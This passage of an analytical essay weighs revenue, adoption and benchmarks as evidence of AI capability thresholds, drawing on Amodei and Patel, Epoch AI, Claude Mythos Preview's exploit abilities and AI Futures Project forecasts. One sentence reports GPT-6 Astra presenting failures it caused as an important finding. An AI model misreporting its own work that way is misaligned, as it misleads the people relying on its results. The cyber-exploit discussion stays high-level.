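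Patel thought this caution made more sense if such AI was still about ten years away. With a country of geniuses, he said, he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of computing, and if banks and drug companies didn't want to use the geniuses, they could start their own companies. This is a strong objection to the food company example, because slow customers matter less if the AI can compete with them. It is weaker against delays that would also hold up a human genius. Amodei pointed out that new drugs still have to be manufactured and go through regulation, and that people are still trying to eradicate polio decades after a vaccine was invented.

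The supply of computing also limits how much AI companies can sell. Amodei estimated that the industry was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and that each gigawatt cost $10 billion to $15 billion a year, which puts the total between $100 billion and $225 billion a year. To earn $3 trillion from that capacity, sellers would have to charge at least 13 times what it cost. Customers might pay that much for AI that could replace well-paid staff, and revenue would then jump before anyone built more data centres.

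Amodei and Patel agreed that AGI had not arrived. Amodei said that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in the room and in Washington would know. They would presumably know from what it did, without waiting for the revenue.

### Safety, reliability and reorganization

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect much longer delays than Amodei does. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, where nobody has shown that a model is reliable, and where people must reorganize their work before they benefit. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* explains that, on this view, each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one.

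Adoption can lag even after a model becomes reliable enough to be useful, because users first have to verify its reliability. A programmer can judge an autocomplete tool in an afternoon, but testing takes much longer when mistakes must be rare. Suppose a hospital would gain from using a model that makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 1,000. To be 95% confident that the model meets this standard, the hospital needs to see about 3,000 cases in a row without such a mistake, which takes five months at 20 cases a day. A single mistake raises the total to over 4,700 cases, or almost eight months. By then the developer has probably released a better model, and the hospital has to choose between testing the new model from the start and adopting the old one.

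If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that progress depends on deployment, capability can't get far ahead of adoption. A medical model that needs hospital experience to improve will not cross three thresholds while hospitals aren't using it. Second Thoughts mentions the counterargument that developers can build some skills, such as writing code, largely in the lab. For those skills, capability could get far ahead of adoption.

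### Ruling out AGI and dating a narrower threshold

Low revenue is much better evidence that AGI doesn't exist than that models lack some narrower ability. Suppose an analyst thinks it equally likely that models have or have not crossed a threshold a year ago, and then sees no surge in adoption. If the threshold is AGI, there might be only a 5% chance of seeing no surge within a year of the crossing. The analyst should then lower the probability that models have crossed it from 50% to about 5%. If the threshold is checking insurance contracts, the chance of seeing no surge might be 70%, because insurers are slow and the market is small. The probability then falls only to 41%. (The 5% and 70% are invented, and the calculation ignores false alarms.)

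Low revenue also can't show whether AI crossed a capability threshold recently. It rules out only crossings that happened longer ago than the longest plausible lag between capability and revenue. If that lag is five years, low revenue in December 2025 shows only that AGI had not been reached before December 2020.

Patel also makes a claim that lies between these two, that AI provides little value outside coding because the models lack the necessary abilities. The best evidence for this comes from users who want to use AI and don't need anyone's approval. Patel, who has no legal department to satisfy, has spent years trying to build AI tools for his own podcast. When he asks a model to find the best clips in a transcript, it does "a seven-out-of-ten job", and he can't teach it to improve the way he could teach an employee. He still hires people for this work.

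If people like Patel try a model and don't adopt it, the model probably isn't good enough for them. But large companies that haven't adopted a tool startups already use, such as Claude Code, are probably just slow. Amodei accepts that missing capability explains some of the shortfall. He told Patel that models have to become more reliable at operating a computer through its screen before they can do work such as video editing, although their score on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in fifteen months.

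### Abilities that waited for a product

A missed threshold is easiest to recognize in hindsight. The model behind ChatGPT already existed in the summer of 2022, but nobody would have guessed from sales at the time how many people would want to talk to it. Coding agents may be another case. Amodei said that large companies were adopting Claude Code much faster than they had adopted plain access to Anthropic's models, which left customers to build their own tools. The models also improved in the meantime, so the agent doesn't explain all of the faster adoption. But if nobody had built coding agents, low sales would have made the models look less useful for programming than they were.

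In each of these examples, a successful product eventually followed the capability. If today's models can already do some kind of work that nobody has built a product for, that capability doesn't appear in revenue or in anyone's list of missed thresholds. We therefore can't estimate how common missed thresholds are by counting the known ones.

### Use inside the labs

Labs use their own models before releasing them, and this use brings in no revenue. When Amodei described Anthropic's tenfold annual growth, Patel joked that the company should have bought a billion dollars of its own products.

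Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15% to 20% overall in February 2026, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. He also said that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code themselves. If his estimates are right, the benefit to the company at least tripled in six months, but Anthropic's own use of the models did not appear in its sales figures. That use could have reduced sales, because staff and customers compete for the same computers when capacity is short.

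These are the impressions of a chief executive, and Patel challenged them. He brought up METR's first trial, whose participants wrongly believed they were working faster, and asked why the lab with the best coding model never keeps its lead. Amodei replied that a 5% speedup had been too small to notice and that the advantage was only now beginning to matter. To settle this, outsiders would need to measure how fast the labs work, which they can't do from revenue.

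### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic deliberately withheld Claude Mythos Preview from most of its customers. It published its findings on April 7, 2026, after about a month of testing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reported that the company offered the model only to a limited group of important industry partners and open-source developers, through a programme for securing software called Project Glasswing. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives the model's ability to develop exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw in software to make it do something its owner doesn't want, as one of the main reasons.

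Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit development, into one scale. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval, 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that both models "substantially exceeded" the pace it had estimated in February, when it had AI's hacking abilities doubling every 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

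Anthropic's revenue showed no corresponding jump, and its growth slowed after the first quarter of 2026. Most customers couldn't buy Mythos Preview, and Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in free credits, so even heavy use by its participants may not have brought in much money.

Some observers doubted Anthropic's motives for restricting the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* sees elements of a publicity stunt, since a company with a better model than its main competitors has little to lose by creating buzz before a commercial launch. That is a good reason not to treat the restriction as proof of a dangerous ability. Epoch AI's estimate doesn't depend on why Anthropic restricted the model, although some of the scores Epoch used came from Anthropic.

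The use of Mythos Preview did have a visible effect outside revenue. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious software flaws on public record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This increase is weak evidence that the model had crossed a threshold in finding flaws, because the organizations were also searching much harder. If they put 3.6 times as much effort into the search in May as in 2025, and found flaws in proportion, the whole increase could have happened without a better model.

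Earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The security startup AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognize several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. In curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* still considers finding unknown flaws the model's most important advance, whereas Epoch AI thinks the clear advance was in exploiting flaws.

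If Epoch AI is right, AI could already find many of these flaws before April, but nobody had been willing to pay for a large search. The surge in recorded flaws would then show when the search was funded rather than when AI became capable of it. Mythos Preview may still have made searching more worthwhile, because it raised fewer false alarms than earlier models. In the decision rule, this lowers c, the cost of checking each result.

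Exploit development, where the measured jump was clearest, is even harder to see in adoption figures. Companies securing their software mainly use exploits to confirm that a flaw is real. Attackers have the most use for exploits, and Anthropic was trying to keep the model away from attackers. Even if they got access, their payments would look the same as other customers' in the revenue figures.

### Which abilities adoption misses

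How long an ability stays hidden depends on what is holding adoption back. A lab can withhold a dangerous model, or reserve a research tool for its own staff, for as long as it likes. A very cheap ability may never earn much money, though it would show up in usage figures. If hospitals have to test a model on thousands of cases, or companies have to reorganize around it, revenue will probably come eventually, but too late to show which model first had the ability.

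Adoption works best as evidence of abilities that a lab sells openly to people who can try them without asking permission and quickly see whether they work. Coding tools for individual programmers come close to this description, although METR's participants misjudged even those. Hacking and automated AI research fit it much less well, because their most important users are criminals, governments or the labs themselves. Flat revenue therefore offers little reassurance about either, and a forecaster worried about them needs someone to test the models directly.

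## How benchmarks and revenue compare

Benchmarks can test a model before customers adopt it, but their scores are also flawed. Which evidence is more reliable depends on what a forecaster needs. Ideal evidence would measure the ability that users pay for, appear soon after a model crosses a threshold, point to a single release, be hard to inflate, and cover many kinds of work. Neither benchmarks nor revenue meets all five criteria, and they fall short on different ones.

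### What a reader could see in June 2024

The scores below come from Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, which accompanied the model's release.

| Benchmark | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agentic coding test | 64% | 38% | not tested |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 92.0% | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 59.4% | 50.4% | 53.6% |
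| MMLU (general knowledge, no examples given) | 88.3% | 85.7% | 88.7% |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 71.1% | 60.1% | 76.6% |
| MMMU (questions about images) | 68.3% | 59.4% | 69.1% |

The first row shows a new threshold in coding. The internal test resembled the job of a coding agent. The model usually had to change three or four files, and sometimes as many as twenty. It could run its code and correct its mistakes, and it succeeded only if the result passed tests it couldn't see. In the bug-fix example, where the threshold is 0.40, a user with these success rates would lose $1.80 per attempt with Claude 3 Opus and gain $21.60 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

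But the reader couldn't tell whether the threshold for an app builder was 40%, 60% or 80%, because nobody had yet sold one. Anthropic also ran the test only on its own models, and outsiders couldn't repeat it. StackBlitz was better placed to judge because it could try the model on the kind of application its shelved prototype had failed to build.

The change barely showed in public benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved three more of HumanEval's 164 problems than GPT-4o, which remained ahead in mathematics and on questions about images. When Anthropic asked people to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with those of Claude 3 Opus, they preferred the new model 60% of the time for coding and 82% for law. Anyone relying on these preferences would have expected the boom in legal work rather than coding.

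HumanEval may have understated the improvement because its problems are short. Suppose a larger task were equivalent to five HumanEval problems, all of which the model had to get right. Claude 3 Sonnet's score of 73.0% would become 21%, Claude 3 Opus's would become 44%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's would become 66%. On the internal test they scored 21%, 38% and 64%. The only justification for using five is that it fits these results, but the example shows how a seven-point gap between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a nearly solved benchmark can become more than twenty points on a harder one. By the same calculation, GPT-4o would score 60%, close behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

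OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark people now quote most for this period, in August 2024, so it did not exist in June. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the problems. The June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.4%, a difference of one problem out of 500. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported the Claude score on October 22, 19 days after Bolt.new went on sale.

If a score of 33% was enough for an app builder, GPT-4o had crossed the threshold about five weeks before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but StackBlitz, Replit and Lovable all built on Claude. Perhaps a good app builder on GPT-4o was possible and nobody made one. The benchmark may also not have measured what mattered to these companies, because its problems come from 12 existing Python projects. Bolt.new writes new web applications, mostly in JavaScript.

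The near tie is also less exact than it looks. Anthropic explains that SWE-bench scores a whole agent, including the software that writes the model's prompts and carries out its actions, and that this software can change the result a lot. For the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic reported 49%, Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists 38%, and AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* gives 53%. These scores differ by up to 15 points, almost as much as Anthropic's own scores for the June and October versions.

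Benchmarks still provided evidence much earlier than revenue did. On the morning of the release, Willison called the model "likely now the single best available LLM", while Simons publicized Bolt.new's first revenue figure 145 days later. A score also applies to one named model, so an analyst doesn't have to guess at a lag. But a score shows when a threshold was crossed only if the analyst knows what score the work requires, and in 2024 that knowledge had to come from companies that had tried to build a product.

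### Faulty problems and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified became less useful as models got better at it. OpenAI, which created it, stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Experienced engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Often the hidden tests required something that the description didn't mention. In one problem, a correct solution failed unless the model named a function "get_annotation". In another, the tests checked fixes for three bugs, although the description covered only one.

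About 82 of the 500 problems were therefore faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty ones would score roughly 84%, only about three points above Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%. This limit may partly explain why Anthropic's testers noticed a much bigger improvement than the score suggested.

A model could still score above 84% if it has seen the answers to some of the faulty problems. The benchmark's problems come from public code that developers use for training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months.

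OpenAI had an interest in discrediting a benchmark on which Anthropic held the record, but it reported the leaks in its own models too. Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch AI made large changes to its test setup in February 2026, so its scores from before and after are not directly comparable.

Faulty benchmark problems matter a great deal for November 2025, when coding agents seem to have become reliable, because scores had little room left to rise. They matter less for 2024, when both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored far below any ceiling. Revenue has no such ceiling. Discounts and new price plans can inflate it, but a developer can't raise it by training a model on benchmark answers.

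### Equal scores and unequal work

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around the ceiling by combining many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark is roughly

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* determines how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When models have solved nearly all of an easy benchmark, they still score differently on harder ones, so the index can keep rising.

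The model with the highest overall score may not be the best at a particular kind of work. Lee splits the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 on software engineering. A startup that used the overall score to choose a model for its coding product would have picked the one that scored lower on software engineering.

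Epoch AI also tests models on 11 tasks that its staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested their successors, which roughly tied on the index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. Neither met the standard for employees on any task.

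Meeting 65% of the criteria is worth much less than 65% of an employee's work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone has to catch such a mistake before the work is useful, and the time this takes is part of L in the decision rule.

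The hand-graded scores also have weaknesses, since they come from only eleven tasks, which reflect the taste of one research organization. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, and put GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it found the model bad at software engineering. The two tests are both meant to imitate real work, but they rank the models differently. Each ranking is probably right for its own tasks. A test that closely resembles one job is good evidence about that job but poor evidence about others, whereas revenue covers every job that customers pay for but doesn't separate them.

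Epoch AI observed one capability threshold almost directly. Its test originally included making a basic chart. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, so the researchers dropped the task and began to automate that step in their daily work. There was hardly any adoption lag because the people who tested the model also used it. No one could have detected this from revenue, because a few charts add almost nothing to Anthropic's sales. The average score doesn't show it either, because it no longer includes the task.

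### Forecasts for 2025

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, about what they expected the state of AI to be at the end of that year. Epoch AI analysed the results. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
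|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

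The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks but far too low on revenue. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024 instead of December. The three companies' actual starting point was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which gives about $22 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains about $6 billion of the $14 billion error. Forecasters also expected much slower growth than the roughly 4.8-fold increase that followed.

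The contrast partly depends on how one measures error. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a forecast can be off in percentage points, and revenue has no such cap. On Cybench, respondents expected models to fail 38% of the tasks and the best model failed 18%, so the forecast was off by a factor of about two, as it was for revenue. Some of the benchmark forecasts also benefited from newer results, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. That raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified record from 55% to 71.7%. The table uses the records after the announcement as starting values.

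A result is evidence that a threshold has been crossed only if the forecaster would have expected a different result otherwise, so even perfectly accurate benchmark forecasts would not make benchmarks good evidence of thresholds. Suppose that in autumn 2025 a forecaster expected the next Claude model to score about 81% on SWE-bench Verified, whether or not it made coding agents reliable. They would then learn nothing about reliability from the actual score of 80.9%. Suppose they also thought that Anthropic's revenue had a 30% chance of tripling within a quarter if agents had become reliable, and a 5% chance otherwise. If they started at even odds, seeing revenue triple should raise their probability that agents had become reliable to 86%.

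A surprise is not enough either, because it may have another cause. If a new price plan raised the 5% in this invented example to 20%, the same tripling would bring the forecaster only to 60%. Revenue was harder to predict in 2025, so there was more to learn from it, but some of that was about prices and sales rather than models.

In the survey, respondents who expected AI to match people by 2030 also forecast the benchmarks about as well as those who expected it later. Although the year's scores were predictable, they would have given almost no help in choosing between these views. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* remarks that the good benchmark forecasts, taken naively, would put AI on track to match people by 2030.

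The respondents underestimated revenue even though they were more optimistic about AI than nearly anyone else. Epoch AI takes this as a possible counterexample to Patel's remark that models become impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only as fast as sceptics predict. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, but in 2025 it grew faster than either optimists or sceptics seem to have expected.

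### From the index to revenue

The AI Futures Project uses a formula to connect the two kinds of evidence. In its update for the second quarter of 2026, it estimates when AI will become an Automated Coder, its name for AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. As one method, it relates the leading developer's annualized revenue, R, to the Epoch Capabilities Index, E. So far revenue has multiplied by 10 for every 15 points on the index, so

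R = R₀ × 10^((E − E₀)/15)

where R₀ is the revenue when the index stood at E₀. One extra point raises revenue by about 17%. The project put the index at 161 at the time of the update, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. A rise of 13 points gives 10^(13/15), or about 7.4. A developer that earned $10 billion a year at 161 would be expected to earn $74 billion a year at 174.

The forecasters don't trust the tenfold figure to hold in the future. They note that revenue also depends on how much computing a company uses to serve customers and what margin it earns, and that revenue might not grow exponentially even if those stayed the same. Their median estimates are that each year revenue will grow five- to sevenfold and the index will rise 15 points. At those rates, a 13-point rise would correspond to a 4.0- to 5.4-fold increase in revenue.

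The formula has no lag term, so revenue responds to a better model immediately. A lag of k months would be easy to add by using the index as it stood k months earlier:

R(t) = R₀ × 10^((E(t − k) − E₀)/15)

But an analyst can't tell from steady growth how large k is. If the index rises 15 points a year, a three-month lag makes revenue 44% lower at every date than it would be with no lag. Fitting R₀ to the revenue data then gives a lower R₀, and the curve fits just as well. Only a sudden change in the index could show how long revenue takes to follow. The formula also has no thresholds, since every point adds the same percentage to revenue. It may be reasonable for projecting revenue over several years, but it can't show when AI crossed a threshold.

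### Why the forecasters prefer a measured speedup

The project gives more weight to coding uplift than to its other two methods. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading AI companies. It is closely related to capability thresholds because it measures what users gain. It is also easier to estimate the uplift an Automated Coder would provide than the revenue its developer would have, because revenue depends on every kind of customer, including people who use AI to write letters.

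The third method uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Earlier in 2026 the AI Futures Project still called this the "best individual piece of evidence" on when AI would automate coding. But nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough.

For uplift, the project offers a simple calculation. If U₀ is today's uplift, U* the uplift of an Automated Coder, and d the time in which uplift minus one doubles, the wait is

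d × log₂((U* − 1)/(U₀ − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts today's uplift at 2, its doubling time at five months and the target at 20, which gives a wait of a little over 21 months. The wait depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of METR's later trial, as something like a lower bound. The wait would be 44 months from that starting point and 13 months from 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff in April 2026.

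The doubling time rests largely on the same staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Kokotajlo argues that the trend holds even if staff exaggerate, as long as they haven't started exaggerating more. That depends on the kind of exaggeration. In METR's first trial, developers believed AI had sped them up by the same factor of 1.25, when it had slowed them down. If Anthropic's staff had made that mistake at the start, uplift minus one would have been negative, so its rise to 3 would have no doubling time. Speedup is a better thing to measure than revenue, but so far its measurements are much less reliable.

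One reader of the update also objected to the target, because speeding programmers up is different from replacing them. If AI did 95% of programming instantly and none of the remaining 5%, programmers would work 20 times as fast, but a company that fired them would finish nothing. Unlike the simple calculation, the project's full model is meant to account for this by including tasks of varying difficulty, some of which AI masters late.

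The methods based on time horizons, speedups and revenue all give similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the forecasters find "somewhat encouraging". This agreement is some evidence for the dates, since the three methods have quite different faults. But it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods and fed them into one model of how fast computing and software improve, so an error in that model would make all the dates wrong.

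The forecasters also had to guess the target for each method. With revenue growing sixfold a year, a target ten times higher delays the predicted date by about 15 months, so a forecaster who had a date in mind could easily choose a target that produced it without noticing. The forecasters admit that this may have happened. They mostly tried not to look at the results before choosing their values, but one of them, Eli Lifland, had seen the output of the simple uplift calculation before setting his own uplift parameters.

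### Extrapolating revenue without a capability measure

In online debates about the project's forecasts, some people argue for ignoring benchmarks and extending the revenue trend until AI accounts for much of the world economy. They say revenue is harder to game than a test score and offers a more natural threshold for human-level AI. AI that earns as much as the rest of the economy combined would clearly qualify, they argue, while it is hard to say what test score would.

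Opponents reply that the result depends on whose revenue is extrapolated. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has a different growth curve from OpenAI. More importantly, a constant growth rate is a poor default assumption for a company, because growth nearly always slows as companies get bigger. A forecaster who relied on earlier startups as a guide would conclude that AI will never take over the economy, since none of those startups did. Predicting otherwise requires a reason why AI companies should keep growing, and the obvious one is that their models keep improving. The supposedly independent method then depends on a judgement about capability.

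A more useful test seems to be whether a company's revenue growth is unusual for its size. Most companies find one successful product and then grow more slowly. A company that still more than doubles its revenue each year at around $100 billion probably keeps finding new uses for its products, as one would expect if its models kept crossing capability thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed this test in 2026, when their combined revenue more than tripled. The test can't show when any single threshold was crossed, but it doesn't require assuming when AI revenue will equal the world economy.

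### Slower revenue and a faster index in late 2026

In late 2026, revenue and the index seemed to diverge. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that the company's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, to $17 billion. A week later, Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, up from the previous record of 169 and ahead of the earlier trend.

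The two reports cover different months. Anthropic's quarter ended on September 30 and it released Fable 5.2 on November 9, so customers' response to that model can't explain the slowdown. A fairer test is to compare quarterly revenue with what the formula predicts for a steadily rising index. If the index rises 15 points a year, revenue should grow by 78% every quarter. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than that in the spring and much more slowly in the summer. Over the two quarters, it grew about 3.5-fold, compared with the 3.2-fold that the formula predicts.

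The formula did even better over a full year. It predicts tenfold growth, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports an actual increase of about twelvefold. This is a weak test because the forecasters derived the tenfold figure from revenue that included much of the same growth. But it suggests that the index tracks revenue over a year and not over a quarter, and telling one model release from the next requires roughly quarterly precision.

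An analyst who used the formula backwards, to infer capability from revenue, would have wrongly concluded that AI progress had slowed by more than half over the summer, just before a record jump. Revenue growth of 144% corresponds to a rise of 5.8 points on the index, and growth of 47% corresponds to a rise of 2.5 points.

Quarterly totals also obscure when revenue grew. In *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)*, Blodget (2026) estimates that monthly revenue hardly rose between July and September. Suppose it was $2.8 billion in April, $3.8 billion in May, $5 billion in June, $5.6 billion in July, and $5.7 billion in both August and September. The third quarter's total would still be 47% above the second's, although nearly all the growth had happened by July.

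Price cuts explain only a little of the slowdown. Anthropic said contractual discounts and lower prices on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, growth would have been 52%. A shortage of computing capacity may also have limited sales. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which a company with spare capacity would have little reason to sign.

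The index also has problems over such short periods. Fable 5.1's score rose from 164 to 166 between Lee's analysis and the October 23 issue of *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), presumably because Epoch AI had added or revised results. Under the formula, those two points would correspond to 36% more revenue, though customers were using the same model.

A higher score may also bring in little money at first, because it hardly matters for tasks on which models are already well past the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, thinks Fable 5.2 is no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. Kan and colleagues add that many tasks already can't justify Fable 5.2's price. If so, revenue depends on how many customers have difficult work that only the new model can do, which the index doesn't measure.

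Fable 5.2 could provide the sudden change needed to measure the lag between the index and revenue. If revenue followed the index immediately, a five-point jump would more than double Anthropic's revenue. If the lag is one to five months, as it seems to have been after Opus 4.5, growth should pick up between December 2026 and April 2027. But Anthropic also made Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30% faster, so a surge in those months would have more than one possible cause.
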